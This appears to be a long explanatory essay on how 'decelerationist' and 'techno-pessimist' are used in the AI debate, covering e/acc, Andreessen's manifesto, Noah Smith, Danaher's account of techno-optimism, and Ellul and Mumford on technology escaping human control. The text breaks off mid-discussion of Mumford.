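# Decelerationism and techno-pessimism in the AI debate

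## What "decelerationist" and "techno-pessimist" mean in the AI debate

Decelerationism is the political position that society should deliberately slow technological change. Techno-pessimism is the view that technology, on balance, does or will do more harm than good. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), writers often use the two terms interchangeably for anyone who opposes techno-optimism, the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. But people can hold either view without the other, and different people use "decelerationist" to refer to different groups.

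The media scholar Gavin Mueller (2020), in *Decelerate Now*, called his own politics decelerationist. He wanted the radical left to slow change in the workplace to give workers time to organise. His models were the Luddites, English textile workers who broke new machines in the 1810s because the machines harmed their trade and communities. Mueller wrote almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he criticised Walmart, Amazon and automation at work. He discussed AI mainly as software that helps decide who gets parole or a job.

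Noah Smith, an economics writer, used the term far more broadly in October 2023. In *Don't be a decel*, published on Noahpinion, he explained "decel" as derogatory slang, short for "decelerationist", for someone who wants to slow technological progress. He applied it to people who fear AI, to campaigners against Covid vaccines and solar power, and to the 1970s campaign against nuclear power, which he thought had probably achieved more than any other decel movement in recent history. Smith granted that most of these people probably wouldn't think of themselves as decelerationists, but he applied the label based on where their attitudes lead.

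Cambridge Dictionary's blog post *New words* (2024) gives a third definition of a decel: someone who expects serious problems from the speed at which "AI and other new technologies" are advancing, and who wants to slow that progress deliberately. The entry does not label the word an insult. It illustrates the term with a TechCrunch passage about Elon Musk and others in the industry who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI research. According to the passage, decels still want new AI, but with more care.

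These definitions classify real people differently. Musk is a decel in the Cambridge example, but he owns an AI company and is the sort of billionaire whose power Mueller wants to curb. Smith also mentions Texas Republicans who want public money for fossil-fuel plants so that cheap solar power doesn't outcompete them. These Republicans are holding a technology back, but nothing in his account suggests they think technology in general is moving too fast. Mueller fits Smith's definition well but Cambridge's only loosely, since speed matters to him mainly because it keeps workers off balance. A claim about what "the decels" want is close to meaningless unless the writer says who is applying the label and to whom.

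### How "decel" became an insult

Smith took the word from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose members want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. It began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it to his followers. Nadia Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* that several readers replied by asking what e/acc was, and that Jezos later admitted the announcement had been a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately provocative joke. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then prominent investors, including Marc Andreessen, had adopted the label.

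The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of that movement's leading figures had come to worry about advanced AI. They feared that somebody would build a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, before anybody knew how to align it, and that it would kill everyone. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its developers and users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

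The philosopher Émile Torres reports in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that Verdon puts the probability of such a catastrophe at "zero or near zero". Verdon and his co-founder Bayeslord have nonetheless said repeatedly that they support work on alignment. They object to basing decisions about technology on fear.

Accelerationists called the worriers "doomers" and "decels". Torres presumes that "decel" was a play on "incel", internet slang for an involuntarily celibate man, which would explain some of the contempt in the term. According to Asparouhova, accelerationists had long associated this timid outlook with people outside the technology industry and were alarmed to find it inside. They pictured a decel as an engineer at a large company who chased promotions and had become passive about the future.

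Events in 2023 gave the word a bigger audience. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the open letter that Musk signed. The letter called for AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. In October, Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the best-known statement of the opposite outlook.

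Then, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" that Saturday, which Fortune (2023) took as confirmation that he saw the affair as a conflict between accelerationists and doomers. NBC Chicago ran a primer on "e/acc vs. decels". It dated the debate to 2021, which may be right for the debate itself but is earlier than any known use of the name "e/acc". The term "decels" had begun about eighteen months earlier as an in-joke about timid programmers. In London, City A.M.'s *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI’s Sam Altman* extended it to President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak because they favoured regulating AI.

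The division into two opposing camps didn't fit the people very well. Altman, supposedly the accelerationist, had asked for government regulation, as Truthdig pointed out at the time. Torres went further and argued that the two sides barely differ in what they hope for, since both want advanced AI, economic growth and a civilisation that spreads through space. On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, Torres puts them an inch apart and places AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, three feet from both. Torres is a fierce critic of both camps and has an interest in making them look alike. Still, the overlap in their aims is well documented in their own writings, which means that many people whom accelerationists call decels are not hostile to technology.

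People who dismiss worries about AI now use "Luddite", an older insult, as well as "decel". In June 2026, as New York moved closer to a pause on new data centres, the investor and White House adviser David Friedberg dismissed the prediction that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". Michigan Public's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) treats "Luddite" as the handy word for mocking anyone who questions technology. Mueller would object that the original Luddites were skilled users of machinery and broke only the kinds that hurt them.

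### What a techno-pessimist believes

Techno-pessimism has had less careful attention than techno-optimism. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher builds his account of the optimist by first asking what a pessimist is, drawing on a 2012 analysis by Paul Prescott. Prescott treats pessimism as a stance, meaning a set of attitudes and beliefs that a person actively maintains over time. Its core is the view that the bad prevails over the good, though pessimists can differ on whether it does so narrowly or by a wide margin.

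Danaher then defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails, and he leaves techno-pessimism as the mirror image. The exact mirror image would be the stance that technology plays a key role in making the bad prevail. The everyday definition, that technology does more harm than good, is slightly weaker, because someone could accept it and still think the world is good overall.

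His template for an optimist's argument turns round easily enough. A techno-pessimist needs:

- some facts, present or forecast;
- a list of values by which to judge them;
- the judgement that, by those values, the bad probably prevails;
- the claim that technology probably plays a key role in that result.

Two people can agree on every fact here and still reach opposite conclusions. Someone who judges by lifespan and income will see the history of the factory as progress, while someone who judges by people's control over their own work may see it as a loss.

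Prescott also distinguishes pessimism from similar attitudes. A fatalist thinks the future is fixed and beyond human control, but can still be an optimist, because that future could be very good. A cynic, in Prescott's sense, thinks people are essentially bad, whereas a pessimist may think people are decent but circumstances defeat them. A pessimist also doesn't have to believe that things are getting worse, and may think instead that they are bad and will stay bad.

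A nihilist who denies that anything is good or bad can't be a pessimist, because pessimism requires some standard by which the bad outweighs the good. Another, more practical kind of nihilism holds that humans are powerless to bring about good. People who hold this view often become pessimists, but a pessimist can reject it and believe that people achieve some good, though too little to outweigh the bad.

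Danaher argues that techno-optimism is interesting only as a view about technology as a whole, and the same should apply to techno-pessimism. Someone who fears AI but welcomes vaccines, dishwashers and solar panels is not a techno-pessimist. In Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias makes the corresponding point about optimists, arguing that technological progress is extremely important overall but that this doesn't mean nuclear reactors should be unregulated.

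Economists use "techno-pessimist" in a different sense, for someone who doubts that new technology will bring large benefits, whether or not they think it harmful. Their standard example is Robert Gordon, who argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great inventions of the century after 1870, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, raised productivity in a way that computing has not matched. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, Smith draws a related distinction between "positive" and "normative" optimism. In economics, a positive claim is about what is or will be the case, and a normative one is about what is good.

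The two kinds of pessimism can lead people to opposite positions. Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) warned that the American economy had begun to plateau, a pessimism like Gordon's. According to The New Atlantis, readers who took that warning seriously helped form the "progress" movement, which wants more innovation and fewer institutional obstacles to it.

In arguments about AI, "techno-pessimist" is often used even more loosely, for anyone who expects AI to turn out badly. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports the view of Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 over his fears about the technology. Hinton thinks techno-utopians and techno-pessimists differ more in disposition and mood than on technical points, and he attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". The paper also reports Andreessen's claim that techno-pessimists are either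 naive or out for money. We can't tell from either remark whether these people think technology as a whole does more harm than good, and Hinton, who spent decades building neural networks, is an unlikely example of someone who does.

### Slowing AI and refusing it

"Slowing AI" is also ambiguous, because it can mean slowing research or slowing deployment. The 2023 letter's signatories wanted labs to pause training stronger models but left existing ones in use. Other people focus on deployment. Mueller cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 85 percent of Americans favoured restricting automation to the most dangerous forms of work. Employers could follow such a rule without laboratories slowing their research. Some measures would affect both. A pause on data centres, for example, would limit the computing power that companies need to train and run models.

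Refusal is a different demand, because going slower doesn't satisfy it. A six-month pause would do little for someone who thinks a particular surveillance tool should never exist. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's harms to marginalised communities, holds that declining to build a harmful system can be the right choice even when the system is feasible. Refusal can also be narrow, and DAIR's researchers are happy to build technology that the affected communities have helped to design.

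The table below groups people by the pace they want for AI and by their attitude to technology in general. The middle row is for people whose argument about AI's pace doesn't depend on an overall judgment of technology.

| Technology in general | Wants AI faster | Wants AI slower, or none |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | Marc Andreessen | Longtermists in effective altruism |
| No overall verdict needed | The White House, in its January 2025 order on AI | Gavin Mueller |
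| More harm than good | Nick Land | Back-to-nature primitivists |

Longtermists are the effective altruists who give the most weight to the far future. Many of them are decelerationists about AI because they have such high hopes for it. They expect aligned AI to make a wonderful future possible, and they want to slow capabilities research so that safety research can catch up.

Land, a far-right philosopher and the main source of modern accelerationism, is their opposite. He has written of the disintegration of the human species as AI improves, and he favours acceleration anyway. His place in the table depends on the values premise in Danaher's template. His forecast is extremely bleak if judged by what happens to human beings, but Land doesn't judge it by that standard.

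In the middle row, the White House order treats AI as a race for national leadership, an argument that doesn't depend on whether earlier technologies, such as the steam engine, did good. Mueller's argument is about who controls machines at work. He criticizes both primitivism, which would give up modern technology for a simpler life, and the belief that technology solves everything. People who use "decel" as an insult treat everyone in the right-hand column as a primitivist.

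Some people don't fit either column. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks that technology is often great for humanity but that AI could be an exception, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of his reply to Andreessen (*AISN #27*). His proposal, d/acc, would speed up defensive and decentralising technologies in particular. Others place themselves in the middle row, such as the blogger Dave Karpf, who calls himself a "tech pragmatist" and suspects that Smith is one without knowing it.

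Techno-pessimism does not by itself imply support for slowing AI down. To get from "technology does more harm than good" to "slow AI down", one must also assume that a slower pace would reduce the harm and that somebody can bring it about. A pessimist who thinks humans are powerless will reject the second assumption and may see no point in trying. Someone who is optimistic about technology in general can accept both assumptions for AI alone.

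### How scholars have sorted the camps

Academic writers have mostly divided the debate differently. Fisher and Severini argue that we should ask whether AI will transform society at all before asking whether it will help or harm it. They call those who say yes "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". People who fear extinction and people who expect abundance are therefore both transformationalists, while a doubter like Gordon is a skeptic. Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to rival ideas about how technology has developed over history, which technical expertise alone can't settle.

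Bristow and colleagues dispute a different split, between AI ethics, which focuses on present harms, and AI safety, which focuses on future catastrophe. They find more than two groups, divided by many separate questions, including how much control people have over the direction of technology and whether a few companies hold too much power. Some people on both the political left and right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously, while others on both sides dismiss it. Bristow and colleagues base their analysis on the published debate and give no numbers for how many people hold each combination of views.

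*The Stories We Govern By*, which Ninell Oldenburg and Papyshev presented at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES), takes the closest look at the camps' own words. It examines one manifesto-style text from each of three groups. The text for those who fear extinction is a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Andreessen's manifesto represents the accelerationists, and DAIR's research philosophy represents critical scholars of AI. The paper compares the future each text describes, its picture of the social order, the role it gives to science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. An accelerationist would call some people in both MIRI's and DAIR's groups decels, but the two groups want quite different things. MIRI wants an internationally coordinated halt or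 strict limits on AI development. DAIR wants communities to have a say in what gets built, and it is the only one of the three that makes refusal central.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also conclude that all three texts are deterministic, in that each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. This seems fair for Andreessen, who treats free markets and new technology as the only road to prosperity, but it is less convincing for the other two. Anyone who warns that "this will end badly unless we act" must believe that acting could change the outcome, which rules out fatalism by Prescott's definition, however bleak the forecast. The sample also has only one text per group, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their results as a snapshot. A single investor's essay represents all accelerationists, including the founders of e/acc, who say they want alignment research to go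 ahead.

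## The techno-optimist case against slowing AI

Opponents of decelerationism argue that slowing AI would do great harm, because technology has done more than anything else to improve human life. Andreessen made this argument in his manifesto, which his investment firm, a16z, still promotes. On 1 January 2026 the firm re-released Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which the firm's two founders discuss the manifesto.

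### Andreessen's argument, step by step

Andreessen begins by arguing that everything good depends on economic growth, and that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it already has. He counts only three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going forever, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources run into limits. He adds that technology made the other two sources possible. He also credits it with solving starvation through the Green Revolution, which brought high-yield crops to poor countries, and pandemics through vaccines.

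Andreessen trusts markets to steer all this, relying on the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". Millions of buyers and sellers each hold a little of the information that an economy runs on, and no central planner can collect it. Prices carry some of that information, and the hope of profit draws entrepreneurs to whatever people want most. Andreessen also argues that investors are not the only ones who gain, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its economic value and the rest goes to everyone else.

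Andreessen believes the production of everything else depends on intelligence and energy. AI would make intelligence abundant, so he calls it "a universal problem solver". He expects it to find cures and to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

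The step about markets is weaker than it looks, because a price reflects what a purchase is worth to the buyer and the seller but leaves out harm to anyone else, such as people who breathe the smoke from a power station. With AI, the worry is that a company that takes a small risk of catastrophe keeps the profit if all goes well, while everybody bears the loss if it doesn't. Nordhaus's figure doesn't address this worry, because it measures only how the gains from technology are divided.

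Andreessen argues that slowing AI would let people die whom it could have saved. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) granted that this would have been a powerful argument if he had stopped there. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked who actually wanted medical AI slowed, and raised the lives AI could end. Hardly anybody campaigns against diagnostic software, though a pause on the strongest general models would also hold back medical research that could use them. Meyer's point about deaths is harder to answer, because delay increases total deaths only if AI would save more people than it would kill, and Andreessen counts only the people it would save.

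Many people who want AI slowed say they like technology in general and object only to AI. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this distinction will become less and less credible. Simple growth models predict that AI capable of replacing human labour would raise economic growth rates tenfold or more, and AI would then drive nearly all innovation. Pausing it today would be like pausing electricity in 1880, because most other technologies depended on electricity. The comparison works well for the benefits but not for the risks, since a system that can do almost any human job can also do far more damage than a generator, and nobody in 1880 had reason to fear that electricity might wipe out humanity.

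Andreessen also lists enemies, which he insists are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone on for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and "de-growth". His list also includes central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, the academic "ivory tower" and the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a possibly dangerous activity until they know more about its safety. He groups deceleration with degrowth and depopulation as a nihilistic wish for "more suffering and death". He thinks people who hold these ideas suffer from ressentiment, a bitterness that gives them mistaken values.

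Axios thought the list undercut his case. The list also makes it hard to tell whom he is answering, because a bank's risk manager, a degrowth campaigner and a researcher who wants superintelligence to be safe have little in common. The researcher probably shares his hopes for abundance.

### The e/acc argument from physics

The founders of e/acc, whom Andreessen names among his "patron saints", wanted a deeper foundation than economics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and Bayeslord (2022) looked for one in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They started from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. According to the theory, when an outside source keeps supplying matter with energy, as the Sun supplies the Earth, the matter tends under some conditions to settle into arrangements that absorb more of the energy and release it as heat.

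Jezos and Bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of this principle because living things capture energy and copy themselves. Intelligence helps living things find more resources. The two writers describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that also compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the organisations most useful to civilisation. They also borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. Regulators, in their view, slow adaptation because they reduce variety and rely on crude models of a system too complex to predict. Jezos and Bayeslord conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. They have no particular allegiance to biological life, and they expect intelligence to move to other materials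 so that it can spread to the stars.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through England's mathematics, accepts it, and denies that it supports e/acc. England built on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. The more entropy (roughly, disorder) a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards, and the likelihood falls exponentially. England used this to compare two states, B and C, that a system could reach from state A. His equation expresses ln[P(A→B)/P(A→C)], the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, as a sum of four terms. Other things being equal, B is likelier than C if:

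- B is closer to thermal equilibrium with its surroundings;
- the system can return more easily from B to A;
- reaching B dissipates more energy on average;
- the amount of energy dissipated varies less from one route to another.

Only the term for average dissipation helps e/acc. Closeness to equilibrium usually counts against living things, which rot once they stop repairing themselves. High dissipation also doesn't require life. Bare soil turns about as much sunlight into heat as a tree does. Mercury, which has no life, dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth, because it is smaller but closer to the Sun. The theory also assumes an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known source of this kind. England's result explains how complex structures can arise where conditions suit them, but it doesn't identify those conditions, let alone show that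 the universe favours an advanced civilisation.

Even if nature did prefer one, it wouldn't follow that people should, any more than the high infant mortality of the past gave parents a reason to accept it. And if people can choose whether to go along with the tendency, it can't be very strong.

Jezos himself needs a value judgement that can't be derived from physics. A defender of his, in a comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, reports that Jezos doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. The *Notes* also dismiss the fear of intelligent but unconscious "zombie" machines, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage, but bacteria have thrived for billions of years, apparently without consciousness.

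The same defender thinks the two sides really disagree about whether markets, left alone, will align AI. That seems to me only partly true of critics, but it fits e/acc's founders well. Their objection to central control is Hayek's, and the physics they added makes it neither stronger nor weaker.

### Noah Smith on why people become "decels"

Smith published *Don't be a decel* on Noahpinion in the week that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman won the Nobel Prize for the work behind mRNA vaccines. He considered the vaccines a triumph and thought an earlier America would have welcomed them with gratitude, as it did the polio vaccine. Instead, a large movement turned against them. He grouped vaccines with solar power and AI because he saw the same thing happen to solar power, despite an enormous fall in the price of panels, and then to AI. Smith recognized that the opponents differ. Hostility to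 vaccines and solar power is mainly on the right, while fear of AI, which he thought was mostly about jobs, is nearly as common in one party as in the other.

He attributes the pattern to the social conflicts of the 2010s. People who no longer felt sure of their jobs, their status or their place in the country came to see new technology as one more upheaval. He notes that the Luddites also lived in revolutionary times. The unrest also gave people an opening to attack those above them. He suggests that educated people on the left who were losing social status resented technology founders and investors, while people on the right resented scientists, who mostly lean left.

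Smith offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. Even if true, it explains why people hold a belief without showing that the belief is false. For vaccines he has separate evidence, since death rates show that they worked. He had nothing comparable for AI, because the harm people feared lay in the future. He also dismissed the fear of extinction as the screaming of "a few online 'rationalists'", and a reader replied that many computer scientists shared it. Status resentment doesn't explain their fear well. Smith's own *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 to 10 percent.

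By then Smith had changed his mind about AI risk. As late as December 2025, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, he was "not very afraid" that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Two months later, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), he compared life with AI to sleeping next to a tiger. When readers asked why, he said in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) that his rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood, but he also gave a more substantial reason. In 2023 he had argued that language models couldn't threaten humanity because they could only talk to people. He had missed that computer code is also a language, so models could write software and act through it. His worst fear was now a terrorist who uses AI to design a hundred deadly viruses and hack automated laboratories into making them. He still thought a robot uprising was unlikely in the near future.

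In September 2026 Smith wanted sceptics of AI risk "properly scared". On 4 December, introducing *AI biosecurity* (2026), his conversation with the writer Ramez Naam, he called protection against AI-designed pathogens humanity's most pressing issue. He is not a straightforward decelerationist, however. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) he doubted that people should be arguing mainly about "pacing", the term that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses for slowing gains in AI capability without halting them. But his change of mind fits poorly with his original grouping, because by his own account he came to fear AI for what it can do, not out of unrest or resentment.

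### The record of false alarms

Optimists also argue that because people have repeatedly panicked about new technology and those panics look silly now, the panic about AI will too. Andreessen names Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper scares about inventions such as the bicycle and the radio, as one of his patron saints. He writes that living standards have risen for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites".

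Old scares show that people easily mistake the unfamiliar for the dangerous. But judging a new warning by the record requires knowing what share of all past warnings proved right, and a collection of failed warnings leaves out the ones that came true. An archive of 200 false alarms would look the same whether ten other warnings had come true, making about 5 percent of the total right, or 200 had, making half of them right.

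Such a collection leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain didn't ban the last type in common use until 1999, and people still die from exposure decades ago because the cancers take so long to appear. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from car exhausts would endanger the public. Companies went on selling leaded petrol, and the lead harmed children's brains for generations. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. In both cases specialists named a particular substance and the injury it caused, which is a better reason to take a warning seriously than the average record of past warnings about technology.

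Some warnings look false only because people acted on them. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the use of CFCs, and the worst damage never occurred. And if a warning of human extinction proved correct, nobody would be left to record it.

A list of warnings that came true would mislead in the opposite direction, and false alarms can do harm. Nuclear power is the optimists' best example. Andreessen says the failure to deploy it widely may be the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution, so campaigners who stopped reactors and got coal plants instead probably caused deaths. Whether to act on a warning depends on how often such warnings come true, how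 bad the harm could be, and what would be lost by taking the precaution.

### Danaher's test for techno-optimism

In 2022, Danaher asked what anyone must show to justify techno-optimism. He hardly mentions AI, but his analysis applies easily to it. Danaher's template has four premises, covering facts, values, evaluation and technology, and the optimist has to defend them all. For AI, the facts might include a forecast that it will help doctors cure common diseases, and the values might be longer lives or greater wealth.

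Andreessen's argument is weakest where he weighs what people gain from machines against what they lose. He concedes that machines take some choices away from people but says material abundance more than makes up for it, without explaining how he weighed the two.

Under the values critique, one of five that Danaher discusses, the optimist has chosen the wrong standards. Smith describes a randomised trial at Anthropic in which software developers who learned a new programming tool with AI help scored 17 percent lower on a quiz about what they had just done than those who learned it without help. This would trouble someone who cares about skill, but perhaps not someone who cares mainly about getting software written. Danaher's optimist replies with "pluralistic overwhelm", which means showing that life improves by so many measures that the critic's favourite is probably among them. That works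 for health and income, but less well for someone who cares most about control over their own work, if AI takes that control away.

The treadmill critique starts from the fact that people get used to improvements. Someone who was astonished by ChatGPT in 2022 may now grumble when a far better model takes a minute to answer. Danaher replies that this affects satisfaction but not everything people value. A patient who lives ten years longer because of an AI-designed drug has gained those years even if she takes them for granted.

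The sustainability critique concerns the resources that growth uses up. AI needs data centres, which need electricity, water and chips. Optimists answer that engineers learn to do more with less, and their usual example is the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and under 13 grams by 2011. Critics respond that total use can rise while use per item falls, which could happen with AI if cheaper answers lead people to ask for many more of them. Danaher adds that growth depends on ideas as well as materials, and that economies can change their sources of energy. His only answer to the objection that the whole universe is running down is some very speculative physics, in contrast to e/acc's confidence about entropy.

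Danaher considers the irrationality critique the most serious. According to this critique, nobody can reliably predict future technology, so confidence that it will turn out well resembles religious faith. AI has proved forecasters wrong in a very short time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, observes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and by autumn 2026 had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Danaher replies that the same ignorance undermines confident pessimism. An optimist can also aim only to preserve what is already good, which requires no faith in future inventions.

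Danaher largely accepts the insufficiency critique, which holds that technology doesn't guarantee good results because people can use it for good or ill. In a test that Smith reports, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on difficult questions about laboratory virology, against an average of 22.1 percent for PhD-level virologists in their own specialities. That knowledge could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Danaher therefore thinks a society needs institutions that generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into working technology. Markets select for profit and democracies for popularity, and neither reliably picks what is good for people in the long run. He disagrees here with Andreessen, who leaves most of the selecting to markets. But he also insists that good ideas, such as Leonardo's design for a helicopter, achieve nothing until somebody builds them.

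Danaher rejects strong techno-optimism because of these last two critiques. In its strongest form, it is the view that good will certainly prevail by a wide margin and that technology is necessary and sufficient for this. Nobody knows enough about the future to be certain, and technology isn't sufficient without the right institutions. Andreessen denies being a utopian, but he comes close to the strong view when he writes that more technology can solve any material problem.

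Danaher defends a modest version of techno-optimism that rests on human agency. He argues that it is reasonable to believe technology can help the good to prevail, but that whether it does depends partly on people choosing good goals and building the institutions to pursue them. He adds that people who believe they can do this are more likely to try, drawing on the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti and on studies of patients with HIV or breast cancer, in which those with positive beliefs about their own influence tended to do better. Studies of patients' recovery are weak evidence about the fate of a civilisation, however, and confidence might just as well make an AI company careless. Danaher partly anticipates this by warning against believing that everything will be fine and sitting back.

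His modest optimism gives no general reason to oppose slowing AI. If a good outcome depends on institutions that can select and control technology, an optimist might want to give them more time. Some accelerationists have come to a similar view. Rao (2026) used the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to argue for a slower pace in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

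## The pessimist case that technology escapes human control

Danaher's modest optimism depends on human agency, but the best-known techno-pessimist philosophers doubted that people could still steer technology at all. Jacques Ellul in France, and Lewis Mumford and Hans Jonas in the United States, wrote mainly between the 1950s and the 1970s, more about factories, weapons and medicine than about computers. They thought that people adopt new machines and methods one at a time, usually for good reasons, and so end up in a society that nobody chose.

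### Ellul and the "one best means"

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) uses "technique" to mean much more than machinery. He starts from the fact that people do most things by some method, as when a fruit picker climbs the tree quickly and leaves the unripe fruit. Technique in his sense begins when people consciously compare methods, measure the results and look for the "one best means" in every field. His examples range from shaving to the Normandy landings and the cremation of thousands of deportees, which show that an efficient method can serve any goal.

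Ellul thinks this search ends up directing itself. Once a specialist can calculate which method is best, nobody else has much choice, because preferring a worse method looks irrational. Rivals then have to follow. In his foreword to Ellul's book, the sociologist Robert Merton gives the example of democracies that must copy an efficient dictatorship's central control and propaganda or fall behind. New methods also cause problems, which people try to solve with more methods. Ellul describes a man who works all day in a clean, carefully designed workplace, comes home with frayed nerves and goes to the cinema, where another industry supplies the adventures his life lacks. Merton stresses that in Ellul's account no one plans any of this.

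Ellul dismissed proposals to control technology, calling it "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". He thought communists were deluding themselves when they expected history to turn technology into freedom, and so were humanists who hoped people would regain control by becoming wiser. Engineers proposed building machines to help people cope with other machines, and Ellul's chief example was the "thinking machines" of his day. They also proposed working out scientifically what human beings need and setting technology's goals accordingly, which he thought would leave out any need that nobody could quantify. By his reasoning, present-day plans to have AI systems supervise other AI systems would just add another layer of technique.

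In *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, Hanks and Hanks find three theses in Ellul's work. Technological autonomy means that technology develops by its own laws, and technological determinism means that it determines how society develops. Technological bluff, a later idea, is the exaggerated talk that hides technology's drawbacks.

The first two theses fit the historical record badly. In 1960 the weekly *L'Express* published predictions by American and Russian scientists about the year 2000, and Ellul took them seriously because Nobel prizewinners had made some of them. The scientists expected routine voyages to the Moon, entirely synthetic food, an end to disease, and a ban on natural reproduction. None of this happened. Engineers knew how to reach the Moon, but the American government stopped paying for the flights in 1972. France still gets most of its electricity from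 nuclear power, whereas Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The two countries had the same physics and the same kinds of specialists, but diverged because of their politics.

Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. In a foreword to the American edition he wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people saw the danger and set out to change course, though this is hard to reconcile with his remark about vanity. A better reply relies on competitive pressure rather than a law or a mysterious force in the machines. A company or country that turns down an advantage may lose to one that doesn't, so all of them adopt it even where all would be better off without it. This suggests that control is possible when rivals can make an agreement and check that the others are keeping it. Governments did this with CFCs, which few companies made and for which chemists found substitutes.

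### Mumford's "magnificent bribe"

Mumford, a historian and critic of cities and machines, thought the problem was much older than modern science. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he argues that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small in scale, relies mostly on human skill and animal power, and stays under the control of the craftsman or farmer who uses it. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into work armies, military armies and bureaucracies. Mumford regards these as the first great machines, with human beings as their parts.

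The ancient version had a serious weakness: its human parts could disobey. Villages resisted, and a break in the chain of command could stop the whole system. Mumford thinks automation has removed this weakness, since a factory or a missile system now needs fewer people who might have purposes of their own. He counts the inventors of computers, nuclear bombs and space rockets as the pyramid builders of the age. An AI system that could do the work of soldiers and officials would reduce the need for such people further than any technology he knew of.

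He argues that people put up with this because they have accepted "a magnificent bribe". Under modern authoritarian technics, ordinary people get a share of the goods, which they did not under the old kings. Anyone may have food, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that most rich people once could not get, provided they ask only for what the system supplies and take it in the form supplied.

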